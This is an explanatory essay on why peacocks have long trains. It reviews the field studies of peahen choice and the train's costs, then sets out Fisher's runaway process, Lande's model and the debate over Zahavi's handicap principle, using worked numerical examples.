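# Fisherian runaway and the peacock's tail as a case of runaway proxy optimization

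## Why did the peacock's tail trouble Darwin, and do peahens choose by it?

Before each breeding season, the male Indian peafowl (*Pavo cristatus*), or peacock, grows a train of feathers up to a metre and a half long, most of them ending in an iridescent eyespot. He fans out the train in front of visiting females, or peahens, and sheds it when the season ends. Biologists have long used the train as their standard example of a trait that seems to do nothing for its owner's survival and may well harm it. The statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher addressed a question Charles Darwin had left open by proposing that a preference for an ornament and the ornament itself can drive each other to extremes. This process, called Fisherian runaway, is one explanation of such traits.

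### Darwin's difficulty

A few months after *On the Origin of Species* came out, Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray in a letter (*To Asa Gray*, 3 April 1860) that the sight of a peacock's feather, "whenever I gaze at it, makes me sick!" Just before this, he recalled a time when "the thought of the eye made me cold all over". He had got over that, he wrote, but now "small trifling particulars of structure" made him uncomfortable.

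The eye had troubled Darwin because it was hard to see how a long series of small changes could build an organ with so many parts that have to fit together. His answer was that each change could have helped its owner to see a little better. But that answer requires every step to be useful, and nobody could name a use for the pattern on a peacock's feather. This elaborate and apparently useless detail was enough to trouble Darwin, who did not mention predators or weight in the letter.

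The peacock's tail troubled Darwin because natural selection makes heritable variants more common when their carriers leave more surviving offspring than others do, and the tail does not help a peacock survive. An animal's *fitness* is its expected number of surviving offspring, which depends on both survival and mating. *Viability* is the survival part alone. An *ornament*, such as the peacock's train, is a conspicuous trait that helps its bearer win mates but not survive. An ornament can still spread if it brings enough extra matings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plain male has an 80% chance of living long enough to breed and then fathers two surviving chicks, while an ornamented male has only a 50% chance but attracts more hens and fathers four. The plain male can expect 1.6 chicks and the ornamented male 2, so the ornament raises fitness even though it lowers viability.

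*Sexual selection* is selection caused by differences in mating success, which Darwin described at length in *The Descent of Man* (1871). In some species males fight each other for females, which explains antlers and spurs. In others the females choose, and Darwin thought this explained the peacock's train. This explanation requires a *preference*, a heritable tendency to mate with partners that show more of some trait. Darwin credited female birds with a "taste for the beautiful" and did not try to derive it from anything else. He wrote, "Why certain bright colours should excite pleasure cannot, I presume, be explained" (quoted in Davis and Arnocky, 2022, *Darwin Versus Wallace*). He compared this pleasure to that of some flavours and scents, and added only that inherited habit had something to do with it.

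Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, at first accepted this but turned against it from about 1876. He later wrote that hens might well enjoy the males' display, but that there was "no proof whatever that slight differences in that display" affected which male they chose. He also denied that animals had an aesthetic sense. He argued that bright plumage was largely due to natural selection because it reflected vigour, helped animals recognise their own species and intimidated predators, while the drab colours of many females hid them from predators.

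Wallace had found a real gap, because selection also acts on a hen's taste. If she prefers ornamented males, her sons will tend to carry the ornament. If the ornament shortens lives, she seems to do worse than a hen with no such preference, whose sons would be sturdier. So why would the preference evolve and persist? Fisher's answer was that the sons inherit their father's attractiveness along with the ornament. But the puzzle assumes that peahens choose by the train and that the train is a burden, and both assumptions have been surprisingly hard to establish.

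### Do peahens choose by the train?

In an interview with Susan Milius of *Science News*, the biologist Roslyn Dakin said of the peacock example, "Everybody uses it without knowing much about how it works." Field biologists began to learn how in the late 1980s at Whipsnade Park in Bedfordshire, England, where peafowl roam free. Peacocks gather to display at sites called leks. The hens walk round, look at several males, mate and leave. The males take no part in rearing the chicks, so a hen's choice of mate gains her no help with them.

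Marion Petrie, Tim Halliday and Carolyn Sanders watched one of these leks and published the result in 1991. *Revisiting Petrie et al. 1991* (2017), on the interview site Reflections on Papers Past, reports that males with more eyespots mated more because hens preferred them. Of the males she had visited, a hen tended to mate with the one with the most elaborate train. *Experimental and natural changes in the peacock's (Pavo cristatus) train* (Petrie and Halliday, 1994) again found a moderate correlation between the number of eyespots and copulations, this time among 27 males across four leks (0.475, where 1 would be a perfect match in rank).

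Males with fuller trains may differ in other ways, so a correlation like this cannot show which trait the hens choose by. In the winter of 1989–90, Petrie and Halliday therefore caught 22 males and cut the 20 outermost eyespots from the trains of 11 of them. Only six of the clipped males later displayed where they could be observed. Those six averaged 2.5 fewer copulations than in the year before, while a comparison group of 15 males averaged 0.4 more. The difference was significant in a one-tailed test, which tests only for a drop (P = 0.035). A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.07.

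The weak point is the comparison group, because only three of its 15 males had been caught and handled, and those three lost two copulations each on average, nearly as many as the clipped birds. Being caught may make a peacock display less. Petrie and Halliday thought this unlikely, because birds caught in an earlier winter had shown no such decline, but they estimated that this check had only a 30% chance of detecting a real effect. Better evidence comes from another of Petrie's experiments, which Milius describes. When the researchers fastened the eyespots back on, the males' success returned.

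Takahashi, Arita and colleagues (2008), in *Peahens do not prefer peacocks with more elaborate trains*, contradicted the earlier findings after following a feral population in Japan for seven years. They photographed each male's train, counted the eyespots, and measured its length and symmetry. According to a University of Maryland summary, *Peahens do not Prefer Peacocks with more Elaborate Trains*, they also counted copulations and recorded how hens behaved towards each male beforehand. No measure of the train consistently predicted mating success. Successful males did spend more time shivering their trains, the rattling part of the display, but the hens' approaches set off the shivering, so it looked more like a result of female interest than a cause. Takahashi and colleagues suggested that the train might be an obsolete signal, which hens once used and now mostly ignore.

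According to Simmons, Petrie and several French colleagues objected that hens may respond to the density of eyespots rather than their number, and that the Japanese team may have had too few males. Dakin, in *furious about eyespots* (2011), rejects most of the criticisms. The Japanese population, at 70 to 100 birds, was as large as those in earlier studies, and the team had used the same methods throughout and seen a couple of hundred copulations. Dakin had just repeated the clipping experiment in North America and seen the males' success fall, so she expected to find a flaw in the Japanese study. But her own data on unclipped males then agreed with its results.

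Both can be true. Dakin and Montgomerie (2011), in *Peahens prefer peacocks displaying more eyespots, but rarely*, found that adult peacocks nearly all grow about 165 to 170 eyespots, and that most of the differences between them come from broken or lost feathers. Cutting off 20 or more leaves a train outside the range that hens normally see. In pooled data on 102 peacocks, Milius reports, males showing only 120-odd or 130-odd eyespots rarely mated at all, while among the more successful three-quarters of the birds the count made no detectable difference. That looks like a threshold. Hens turn down a male with a badly depleted train, there are few such males about, and something else decides between the rest. (Dakin had no data on whether any individual hen applies a threshold.)

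A threshold preference penalises males who fall short, but it gives no advantage to a male with 180 eyespots over one with 165. It can maintain the train's present size but not increase it. If peahens' choices drove the train to its present length, they must once have had a more open-ended preference than the one Dakin and Montgomerie found for eyespot number, or a preference for some other feature.

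Eyespot colour is the best candidate so far for what peahens choose by. Loyau and colleagues (2007), in *Iridescent structurally based coloration of eyespots correlates with mating success*, found that males with brighter eyespots mated more, and that hens visited and mated more with males whose eyespots shifted more in colour contrast. Dakin and Montgomerie (2013), in *Eye for an eyespot*, modelled how the colours look to a peahen from her viewing angles. Among 34 males in three feral populations, eyespot colour accounted for half of the variation in mating success, and nearly all of that was due to the blue-green ring. When they covered the eyespots of nine males, those males' copulations dropped almost to zero. The masking shows that hens care about eyespots, but like the clipping, it produces a bird that no hen would normally meet. The evidence on colour comes from unaltered males, so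 it is more relevant to ordinary choice, but it is a correlation in a small sample.

It is also unclear whether hens could use the number of eyespots to choose a mate. Live Science's *Not Impressed* describes a 2013 study in which peahens wearing eye-trackers looked mostly at the lower part of the display and rarely at the male's head or anything above it. Science Japan's *Indian Peafowls can recognize numbers and have ability to count* (2025) describes an experiment in which six zoo peafowl learned to peck the panel with more dots, or with fewer, for cabbage. They succeeded even when the total black area was the same on both panels. But the panels had only one to five dots, and telling 150 eyespots from 165 is a much harder task.

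Peahens may have little variation to choose from. Singh and Jagadeeshan (2025), in *A long tail of truth and beauty*, examined museum specimens and found that the train feathers grow from alternating rows of 10 and 11 follicles. They argue that a bird adds whole rows as it ages, and that no genetic mechanism adds eyespots one at a time. They propose that hens judge size, vigour and beauty together, but say the target of the hens' choice is still unknown. Even when a trait does vary, females may not choose by it. In the capercaillie, a large grouse that also displays at leks, *A lot of variation and asymmetry in the white patches* (2026) reports that the white markings on males' tails differ greatly from bird to bird but have no association with mating.

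*Explaining sex* (2025), which attacks sexual selection theory as a whole, goes much further. It uses the Japanese study to argue that peacock researchers no longer think the train serves to attract females. That is hard to reconcile with the peacocks that lost nearly all their matings when their eyespots were covered. Large differences clearly matter to peahens, but Wallace's challenge was about slight ones. The evidence that slight differences matter is a few correlations with colour, and the findings on eyespot number mostly suggest they don't.

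### What does the train cost?

Graham Askew of the University of Leeds tested the other premise, that the train makes it harder for a peacock to escape predators such as leopards and tigers. The train's feathers weigh about 300 grams, roughly 6% of an adult male's weight. The University of Leeds' *Peacock's train is not such a drag* (2014) reports that Askew used two high-speed cameras to film five peacocks taking off, then clipped their trains at the end of the season and filmed them again. He calculated from the films that each bird put essentially the same power into gaining speed and height over the first two wingbeats with and without its train. In a wind tunnel the train doubled the drag, but a bird taking off uses very little of its power to overcome drag. A large effect on takeoff therefore seems unlikely, but five birds are too few to exclude a small one, which might matter when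 a leopard is close behind.

More surprisingly, peacocks moving on the ground used less energy with a full train than without one. In *The peacock train does not handicap cursorial locomotor performance*, Thavarajah, Tickle and colleagues (2016) put peacocks on a treadmill inside a sealed box and calculated their energy use from their breathing. They tested ten birds in May, with full trains, and nine in November, when the new feathers did not yet reach past the body. At 0.75 metres per second, the fitted curves give about 20.6 watts with a full train and 23.4 watts without, and the birds' stride did not change.

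The train itself can hardly have reduced the energy a peacock needs to walk. Other things about the bird also change between November and May, and Thavarajah and colleagues suggest that breeding-season hormones may build up muscle. If so, the extra muscle may offset energy that the train requires, making its effect hard to detect. Askew's experiment avoids this problem because clipping the train leaves the rest of the bird unchanged. Despite the title of Thavarajah and colleagues' paper, no bird in their study ran. The top speed was one metre per second, a gentle walking pace for a human. How well a peacock sprints or turns with a full train remains untested.

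A conspicuous animal might also be easier for predators to find. Kane and colleagues (2019), in *How conspicuous are peacock eyespots and other colorful feathers*, modelled how the train would look to mammals with two types of colour receptor, where peafowl have four. In their model, these predators could not tell the colours that stand out strongly to a peahen from green leaves, and the train's texture also resembled foliage. This result applies to feathers seen among vegetation, and a peacock shaking and rattling his train in the open is presumably easier to notice.

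There is little direct evidence on deaths, and it is mixed. In the Japanese population, the males that predators killed had significantly longer trains than the survivors, but no more eyespots. At Whipsnade, Petrie found that predators were more likely to kill males with low mating success. That could mean that attractive males are also sturdier, which bears on whether a train reveals its owner's quality. Such a difference could also hide a danger of the train, because a strong male might survive despite it.

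Growing and displaying the train certainly take energy. Askew estimated that growth alone uses about 3% of a male's daily energy budget. The train does not leave him barely able to get off the ground, as is popularly believed. But nobody has measured its total effect on viability, which matters most for the theory, and the main field studies of mate choice took place in feral populations in England, Japan and North America, far from the predators among which the bird evolved.

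### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A *proxy* is an observable measure that stands in for a goal that is hard to observe. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. If a school's funding depends on test scores, for instance, its teachers can drill pupils on past papers, which raises scores without improving understanding. A peahen cannot inspect a male's genes, but she can see his train. If hens choose by the train, selection favours whatever makes it more attractive, whether or not the male is otherwise any better.

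## How can a preference and an ornament drive each other to extremes?

Fisher filled the gap that Wallace had found in Darwin's account by treating taste as a trait that evolves, like a beak or a wing. A preference spreads if hens that have it leave more descendants than hens that lack it. He sketched the argument in a 1915 essay and developed it in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930).

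### Fisher's argument

The process starts with a trait linked to vigour. If males with slightly longer tails were healthier among the peacock's ancestors, hens that preferred longer tails would have had healthier chicks, and the preference would have become more common. Lande and Arnold (1985), in *Evolution of Mating Preference and Sexual Dimorphism*, attribute to Fisher the idea that the preference may be useful at first and only later grow strong enough to push males away from the form that survives best.

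Once the preference is common, a long-tailed male has a second advantage because hens like long tails. This advantage does not depend on the first, so long-tailed males can still father more chicks than other males even if tails grow past the best length for survival. The hens that choose them will have sons that do the same.

The preference spreads along with the tail because hens with a strong preference tend to mate with long-tailed males. Their chicks tend to inherit genes for the preference from the mother and genes for a long tail from the father. A chick of either sex can inherit both sets of genes, but only sons grow the tail and only daughters have the preference. Genes for the preference and genes for the preferred trait therefore tend to occur in the same individuals, which biologists call a *genetic correlation*. When long-tailed males father more than their share of chicks, they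 also pass on more than their share of preference genes. As more hens become choosy, a long tail brings even more matings.

Fisher wrote that the ornament and the preference "must thus advance together", in a passage reproduced in Memorial University's *Runaway Sexual Selection*. He expected them to develop at a speed proportional to the development already attained, and so to grow in a geometric progression.

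A peahen that chooses a sturdy, plain male while most other hens prefer long trains can expect fewer grandchicks. In the invented example used earlier, a plain male can expect 1.6 surviving chicks and an ornamented male 2. If sons take after their fathers completely and every hen hatches two sons, a hen that chooses an ornamented male can expect 4 grandchicks through her sons, while one that chooses a plain male can expect 3.2. The plain male's sons are more likely to live, but other hens pass them over. This disadvantage lasts only as long as most hens prefer long trains. If most stopped caring about trains, so that an ornamented male who lived to breed fathered 2.5 chicks instead of 4, he could expect only 1.25, and the hen with plain sons could expect more grandchicks.

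Fisher named two checks on the process. First, the ornament can become so harmful that deaths among ornamented males cancel their mating advantage, and both ornament and preference stop evolving. Second, the ornament can kill so many males that few remain for each hen. Even less ornamented survivors then find mates easily, so a hen gains less by having highly ornamented sons.

### A gene and its copies

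*On the logic of Fisherian sexual selection* (Veller, Muralidhar and Haig, 2020) explains the process by following a single preference gene. The gene doesn't affect how many chicks a hen raises, but it makes her more likely to mate with an ornamented male. An ornamented male is more likely than others to carry the same gene, because his mother may well have chosen his father for the ornament. The hen's preference therefore tends to increase the mating success of males that carry copies of the gene.

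A male can carry the two genes together in two ways. He may inherit the preference gene from his mother and the ornament gene from his father, because his mother chose a male with the ornament. Or he may inherit both from the same parent, because the reshuffling of chromosomes in earlier generations brought them together. In simulations by Veller and colleagues, the two routes contributed about equally when the genes reshuffled freely, but the first mattered far more when the genes lay close together on a chromosome.

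The simulations also show how common a preference has to be before fashion can spread it. In one of them, two copies of the ornament gene reduced a male's survival by 20%, and hens with two copies of the preference gene were three times as likely to mate with such a male as with a plain one. The ornament gene started at a frequency of 5%. Both genes spread when the preference gene started at 25%, but when it started at 15%, the ornament died out and the preference became rarer. Fisher's first stage matters because something other than fashion has to make the preference common enough.

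Veller and colleagues built on Mark Kirkpatrick's 1982 model, which has one gene for the ornament and one for the preference. Kirkpatrick showed that an ornament that harms survival can spread and persist, and that the population can settle at many different combinations of ornament and preference. But with only one ornament gene, a male either has the ornament or doesn't, so the ornament can't become more extreme once every male has it. Mead and Arnold (2004) point out in *Quantitative genetic models of sexual selection* that this kind of model cannot produce a runaway trait. A runaway requires a trait that many genes affect and that can keep growing, such as the length of a train.

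### Lande's model

Fisher published his argument only in words. In letters to Charles Galton Darwin, grandson of the naturalist, he also gave a simple mathematical model, but its inconsistencies make its numerical conclusions wrong. The corrected model still produces a runaway. Depending on its parameters, the average ornament and preference may rise until selection has used up the genetic variation, grow exponentially, or grow faster than exponentially.

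Russell Lande's model of 1981 became the standard one. Let *z* be the average size of the ornament among males and *y* the size that the average hen likes best, with 0 as the size that is best for survival. In each generation:

- *z* changes by ½ × *G* × *b*
- *y* changes by ½ × *B* × *b*

Here *b* is the net selection on the male ornament, which is positive when males with larger ornaments leave more offspring. *G* is the ornament's genetic variance, or how much males' ornaments differ because of their genes. *B* is the genetic covariance between ornament and preference, which measures how far genes for a larger ornament go together with genes for preferring a larger one. The halves appear because only males grow the ornament, so selection acts on only one of each chick's parents.

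Lande assumed that a hen raises the same number of chicks whichever male she picks, so selection does not act directly on the preference in these equations. Her sons' success counts in the next generation, as selection on the ornament, and the average preference changes only because the ornament does.

When selection is weak, *b* = (*y* − *z*)/*v* − *z*/*w*. The first term is the effect of the hens' choices, which favour males near *y*, and the second is the effect of survival, which favours males near 0. The hens' preference and the males' chance of survival both follow bell curves, with squared widths *v* and *w* respectively. With *w* = 25, for instance, a male 5 units from 0 is about 61% as likely to survive as a male at 0.

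The two effects cancel wherever *y* = (1 + *v*/*w*)*z*. The possible resting points form a line because, for any size of ornament, some preference is strong enough to maintain it. Whether a population moves towards the line depends on *B*/*G*, the amount the preference shifts for each unit the ornament shifts. If *B*/*G* is below 1 + *v*/*w*, the ornament catches up with the preference and the process stops. If *B*/*G* is above 1 + *v*/*w*, the preference gets further ahead every generation, which is Fisherian runaway.

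If *v* = 10, *w* = 25 and *G* = 1, the threshold is 1.4. Males start with ornaments of the best size for survival (*z* = 0), and hens prefer slightly larger ones (*y* = 1). Net selection is then 0.1, and the average ornament grows by 0.05 in the first generation. If *B* = 0.5, the preferred size rises by 0.025, and net selection falls to 0.0955. If *B* = 2, the preferred size rises by 0.1, and net selection increases to 0.103. The table shows both cases, along with one in which the preference cannot respond (*B* = 0).

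| Generation | *B* = 0: ornament, preference | *B* = 0.5: ornament, preference | *B* = 2: ornament, preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 10 | 0.37, 1 | 0.41, 1.21 | 0.57, 2.15 |
| 50 | 0.70, 1 | 1.00, 1.50 | 5.64, 12.28 |
| 100 | 0.71, 1 | 1.10, 1.55 | 30.4, 61.7 |

With *B* = 0.5 the process stops near *z* = 1.11 and *y* = 1.56, where the average male is still about 98% as likely to survive as a male of the best size. With *B* = 2 the distance from the line grows by 3% a generation, the geometric progression Fisher expected. The average male's chance of survival is about half that of a plain male by generation 50, and would be about a hundred-millionth by generation 100. No species could get that far. Lande's equations assume weak selection, constant genetic variances and a mate for every hen. These assumptions would all fail much earlier, and Fisher's checks would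 then limit the process.

The equations apply equally to large and small ornaments. If the hens had initially preferred ornaments slightly smaller than the best size, the ornaments would have shrunk at the same rate.

### Why doesn't a shared taste hold the ornament still?

The source of the positive feedback isn't obvious, because Fisher's argument can seem to imply stability. If most hens prefer males of size 1, they will prefer sons of size 1 to sons of size 2, and smaller sons also survive better. A hen would therefore seem to do best by choosing a male between sizes 0 and 1, and the average should settle there.

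The reasoning is correct if the hens' preference stays fixed. In the column for *B* = 0, the preference remains at 1 and the ornament settles at 0.71, a compromise between the preference and survival. But the preference changes if it is genetically correlated with the ornament. While the average ornament is smaller than the compromise size, males with larger ornaments have more offspring. These males tend to be the sons of hens that prefer larger ornaments, and they pass on their mothers' preference. The average preference therefore rises above 1, although no hen gains anything by preferring a larger ornament than the majority does.

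The compromise size rises with the preference. With *B* = 0.5, it rises more slowly than the males grow, and they reach it at 1.11, which is larger than the size the hens first preferred. With *B* = 2, it rises faster than the males grow, and they never reach it. The objection assumes that each hen's taste adjusts to whatever is best given everyone else's taste. In Lande's model, tastes instead change because of which males had the most offspring.

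The threshold for runaway depends on the kind of preference hens have. The example uses what Lande called an absolute preference, where each hen has an ideal ornament size whatever the males around her look like. With a relative preference, a hen likes males whose ornaments exceed the current average by some amount. Under Lande and Arnold's equations, the threshold then falls from 1 + *v*/*w* to *v*/*w*, or from 1.4 to 0.4 with the numbers above. The value *B* = 0.5, which led to a standstill under an absolute preference, now produces a slow runaway, growing by 0.5% a generation. Lande's third kind is an open-ended preference, where hens have no ideal size and always prefer a bigger ornament.

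Hall, Kirkpatrick and West (2000), in *Runaway Sexual Selection When Female Preferences Are Directly Selected*, compared the three kinds and found that open-ended preferences were especially prone to runaway, while absolute preferences ran away only if females differed very widely in what they preferred. A covariance cannot exceed the square root of the product of the two variances, so in the example, *B* = 2 with *G* = 1 is possible only if the genetic variance in preference is at least 4. Since the threshold for an absolute preference is always above 1, hens must vary more in the size they like than males vary in the size they grow.

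Genes may rarely vary in this way. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* (2014) describes simulations in which the genetic variances could change from one generation to the next, as in a real population. In one of the preference models, no run met Lande's condition for runaway. Mead and Arnold also think that natural populations more often come to rest on the line than run away from it, because coming to rest requires less extreme genetic values. The ornament can still end up exaggerated, as it did with *B* = 0.5, but it stops growing.

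### When choosing has a cost

Lande's model assumes that a hen loses nothing by choosing between males. A real peahen that walks round a lek comparing males spends time and energy, and perhaps attracts predators. In the model, even a slight disadvantage of this kind is enough to erode the preference, because on the line of resting points a hen gains nothing by being choosy. A son with a slightly larger ornament attracts more hens but is less likely to survive, and the two effects cancel exactly.

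CSHL Press' *Evolution of Female Preferences* explains that the population moves along the line to whatever preference is best for the females' immediate fitness. If females do best by not choosing at all, the preference disappears and the ornament shrinks back to the size best for survival. Mead and Arnold report that results like this made biologists lose interest in Fisherian models for a time.

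Later models revived the idea of runaway. Hall and colleagues found that runaway is less likely, but still possible, when being choosy lowers a hen's reproductive success, provided that hens with strong preferences actually mate with the most ornamented males. In other models, the ornament and preference never settle but alternate between exaggeration and decline.

Mutation can also sustain a preference that leaves choosy hens with fewer offspring. A long, patterned train is easier to spoil than to improve, so most mutations that affect it probably make it less attractive. If so, every generation contains some males with substandard trains, and a hen that avoids them has more attractive sons, so choosing remains beneficial even after the average train has stopped growing. In models of traits affected by many genes, this works only if mutations tend to reduce the ornament. Veller and colleagues,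 using a model with one gene for the ornament, found that such a preference could spread even when mutations mostly *created* the ornament, as long as some mutations removed it and choosing did not reduce the number of offspring too much.

The eyespot threshold that Dakin and Montgomerie found is roughly what one would expect if hens were avoiding males with damaged trains. But chicks do not inherit broken feathers, so a hen that avoids depleted trains would not necessarily have sons with better trains.

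### Does the genetic correlation exist?

All these models depend on genes for the preference and genes for the ornament occurring together. Researchers can test this by comparing brothers and sisters, or males and females from the same inbred line. If the genes do occur together, females from families with attractive males should have a stronger preference for such males. In 1993 Theo Bakker reported a positive genetic correlation of this kind in sticklebacks, small fish whose males turn red in the breeding season.

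Two studies of fruit flies reached different results. Ratterman, Rosenthal and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic Variation and Covariation in Male Attractiveness and Female Mating Preferences*, used ten inbred lines of *Drosophila melanogaster*. Flies from the same line are almost identical genetically, so comparing a line's males with its females shows what nearly the same genes do in each sex. The researchers paired males from every line with females from every line, in 1,322 trials, and timed how long each female took to accept the male. They considered a line's males attractive if females accepted them quickly, and its females choosy if their acceptance times varied a lot between males of different lines. Lines with more attractive males also tended to have choosier females (correlation about 0.77, P = 0.008).

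The correlation is strong, but it comes from only ten lines, and inbreeding may alter both how flies look and how they choose. Choosiness also differs somewhat from Lande's *y*, because a female can discriminate sharply between males without preferring a more extreme one. Females from different lines also disagreed about which males were best.

Ingleby, Hunt and Hosken (2013), in *Genotype-by-Environment Interactions for Female Mate Choice of Male Cuticular Hydrocarbons*, studied a related species, *Drosophila simulans*. They kept females from 20 inbred lines at 23°C or 25°C and recorded in 2,239 trials whether each female mated within three hours. Females use the chemistry of a male's waxy coating in choosing a mate, so the researchers scored males from the same lines on how attractive their coating was. They calculated four genetic correlations between female preference and male attractiveness,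 one for each combination of male and female temperatures. These ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. All were positive, as Fisher's argument predicts, but none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against the correlation. For flies kept at 25°C, the estimate was 0.38, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.71, so the true value could be zero or quite large. The attractiveness score did not include the males' song and dance. More seriously, "preference" here meant how readily a line's females accepted males in general, and a female that accepts every male has no preference in Fisher's sense.

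Runaway depends on *B*/*G*, so even a well-established correlation would not by itself show that an ornament is running away. In the worked example, a correlation of 0.77 would bring *B*/*G* above 1.4 only if the genetic variance in preference were more than 3.3 times the variance in the ornament. The correlation would not show that the ornament is arbitrary either, because Mead and Arnold found that runaway is possible in every kind of model they reviewed, including those in which a male's ornament reflects his genetic quality.

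## Does a costly ornament have to be an honest one?

In Lande's model, a peahen learns nothing useful from a male's train except that other hens will like his sons. The Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi thought that hens must be getting more than this. He argued that the burden of the train makes it an *honest signal*, one that carries true information about the quality of the animal that gives it.

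### Surviving as a test

Zahavi (1975) began *Mate Selection* with an objection to Fisher. Hens can judge males by voice, colour and movement as well as by any one ornament. If an exaggerated ornament stopped correlating with quality, hens that ignored it and judged males by their other traits would get better mates, and the preference for it would fade. Zahavi concluded that an ornament that lasts must help hens find good males.

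His explanation of how it helps became known as the *handicap principle*, the claim that a signal is reliable because it puts its bearer at a disadvantage. A long, bright train makes a peacock easier to see and slower to escape, so a male that has reached breeding age with one has passed a test that a plain male hasn't faced. A hen would do better with an equally good male that had no train, but she can't tell which plain males are that good. Zahavi thought it obvious that the train reduces a male's chances of survival, although later experiments have struggled to detect this effect.

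To illustrate the test with invented numbers, suppose that 90% of strong males and 60% of weak ones survive to breed without a train, but only 60% and 15% survive with one. If each group starts with 100 strong and 100 weak males, 90 of the 150 survivors without trains are strong (60%), compared with 60 of the 75 survivors with trains (80%). A hen is therefore more likely to get a strong mate if she chooses a male with a train.

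### The sons inherit the burden

John Maynard Smith (1976), in *Sexual Selection and the Handicap Principle*, pointed out that chicks inherit the train as well as the strength. In the example, suppose chicks take entirely after their fathers and other hens don't care about trains. On average, 78% of a plain male's sons survive, but only 51% of the sons of a male with a train. His daughters inherit the strength without growing the train, so 84% of them survive instead of 78%, a much smaller gain than the sons' loss.

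Maynard Smith thought that verbal argument could not settle whether the daughters' gain might sometimes be enough, so he simulated a population with one gene for strength, one for the ornament and one for the preference. With only one choosy hen in a thousand at the start, the ornament brought almost no extra matings and could spread only through its value as a test of males. Both the ornament and the preference became rarer, however harmful he made the ornament. When a fifth of the hens were choosy from the start, both could spread as long as the ornament cut survival by no more than about 20%. But they spread through Fisher's process, which works best when the ornament does no harm.

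Zahavi's test did work in a version where sons did not resemble their fathers in the ornament, provided the ornament reduced weak males' survival by a larger proportion than strong males'. Maynard Smith considered it "special pleading" to assume that kind of inheritance.

Zahavi (1977) replied in *The Cost of Honesty* that these models were too simple because real animals adjust their ornaments to their condition. Young or weak deer grow small antlers or none, and a strong animal is probably harmed less than a weak one by an ornament of the same size. If an animal grows a larger ornament than its condition can support, selection removes that animal. As long as males stay honest, the harm to the population can be small. This was a considerable change from the 1975 argument, in which the ornament revealed quality by killing weak males that carried it, because weak males now did best by growing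 less of it.

### Grafen's model

The biologist Alan Grafen turned the newer argument into a game between males and females. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps* (Grafen, 1990), each male has a quality hidden from hens and a visible level of advertising. Males follow a rule for how much to advertise given their quality, and hens follow a rule for inferring quality from advertising. A hen loses by guessing too high or too low. Grafen looked for pairs of rules where no male or hen could do better by switching to a different rule.

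Grafen proved that if better males advertise more when males' advertising and hens' responses are in equilibrium, the advertising must be honest and costly, and more costly for worse males relative to what they gain from it. Hens that misread the signal do worse than hens that read it correctly, so at equilibrium they read it correctly. A weak male that advertised like a strong one would therefore get a strong male's matings. In Grafen's model, the difference in cost makes this level of advertising unprofitable for the weak male but profitable for the strong one.

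In Grafen's own example, a male's chance of survival is *q* to the power *a*, where *q* is his quality and *a* his advertising. Each extra unit of advertising costs a male of quality 0.8 a fifth of his remaining chance of survival, but it costs a male of quality 0.4 three-fifths. Matings rise with the cube of the quality that hens perceive. If the worst males have a quality of 0.2 and advertise at the minimum level of 1, Grafen's formulas give:

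| Quality | Advertising | Chance of survival | Matings, relative to the worst male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2.7 | 8.5% | 8 |
| 0.8 | 6.9 | 21% | 64 |

Advertising cuts the best males' survival from 80% to 21%, which is about the same as the worst males' survival. Comparing the survival of males with large and small ornaments is therefore a poor way to measure how much an ornament reduces survival, as Grafen warned. The same caution applies to Petrie's finding that predators killed more of the unpopular peacocks at Whipsnade.

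Grafen wrote that Zahavi's main claims were "thus vindicated", and most biologists agreed, including Maynard Smith. But his model leaves out genetics. Grafen's companion paper includes it, but in that paper quality comes from the environment and hens benefit by having more young. This leaves open whether good genes can make up for having sons burdened by the ornament.

### Is it the cost that keeps the signal honest?

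If growing a train triples the matings of the strong and weak males described earlier, a male benefits from growing one as long as he keeps more than a third of his original chance of survival. The table multiplies survival by matings, counting a plain male's matings as 1.

| Effect of the train on survival | Strong male, without and with train | Weak male, without and with train | Who gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
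| Strong: 0.9 to 0.6; weak: 0.6 to 0.15 | 0.9, 1.8 | 0.6, 0.45 | Only the strong male |
| Halved for both | 0.9, 1.35 | 0.6, 0.9 | Both |
| Strong: no change; weak: 0.6 to 0.15 | 0.9, 2.7 | 0.6, 0.45 | Only the strong male |

When the train halves every male's survival, hens cannot use it to identify strong males. Both strong and weak males grow it, and 60% of the survivors are strong, the same as among plain males. When the train is no burden to a strong male, it is still an honest signal of strength, because a weak male would lose by growing one. Honesty therefore depends on how the burden differs between strong and weak males, not on how heavy it is.

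In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) call the principle an erroneous hypothesis and argue that Grafen had modelled Zahavi's 1977 idea and mistaken it for the 1975 one. Grafen wrote that "the signal is selected because it reduces the fitness of its bearer", but added in the next sentence that the extra matings more than make up for the loss. Penn and Számadó argue that these extra matings are the whole explanation. In their view, males grow ornaments despite the cost, as Darwin thought, and the resources they put into attracting mates are an investment, no more wasteful than those they put into finding food. Richard Dawkins had objected in the 1970s that if selection favoured burdens for their own sake, it should produce males with only one leg and one eye.

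They also argue that a signal can sometimes be honest without differences in cost. A hungry nestling gains more from a meal than a well-fed nestling does, so begging can be honest even if it is equally dangerous for both. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) would talk about trade-offs instead of costs, and they cite the experiments on the peacock's train among the evidence against the handicap principle. Those experiments are evidence against a large cost, but they can't show whether the same train would cost a weak peacock more than a strong one, because nobody has compared the two.

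Defenders of the theory concede a lot of this. In *Honest signalling made simple*, Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues (2023) agree that not all honest signals must be costly. But they defend what they call the handicap hypothesis, which holds that costs that fall more heavily on some signallers can keep a signal honest, and that honest signallers sometimes bear substantial costs too. How large a cost honest animals bear depends on how steeply the cost rises. Paper wasps, for example, show their fighting ability by the pattern of spots on their faces. The pattern probably costs very little to grow, but other wasps attack weak individuals that have a strong wasp's face.

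Much of the remaining disagreement is over the word "handicap". Both sides accept that a weak male must end up worse off if he cheats. Chisausky and colleagues apply the word to the top row of the table, while Penn and Számadó reserve it for Zahavi's claim that waste itself makes a signal reliable, a claim that the middle row contradicts.

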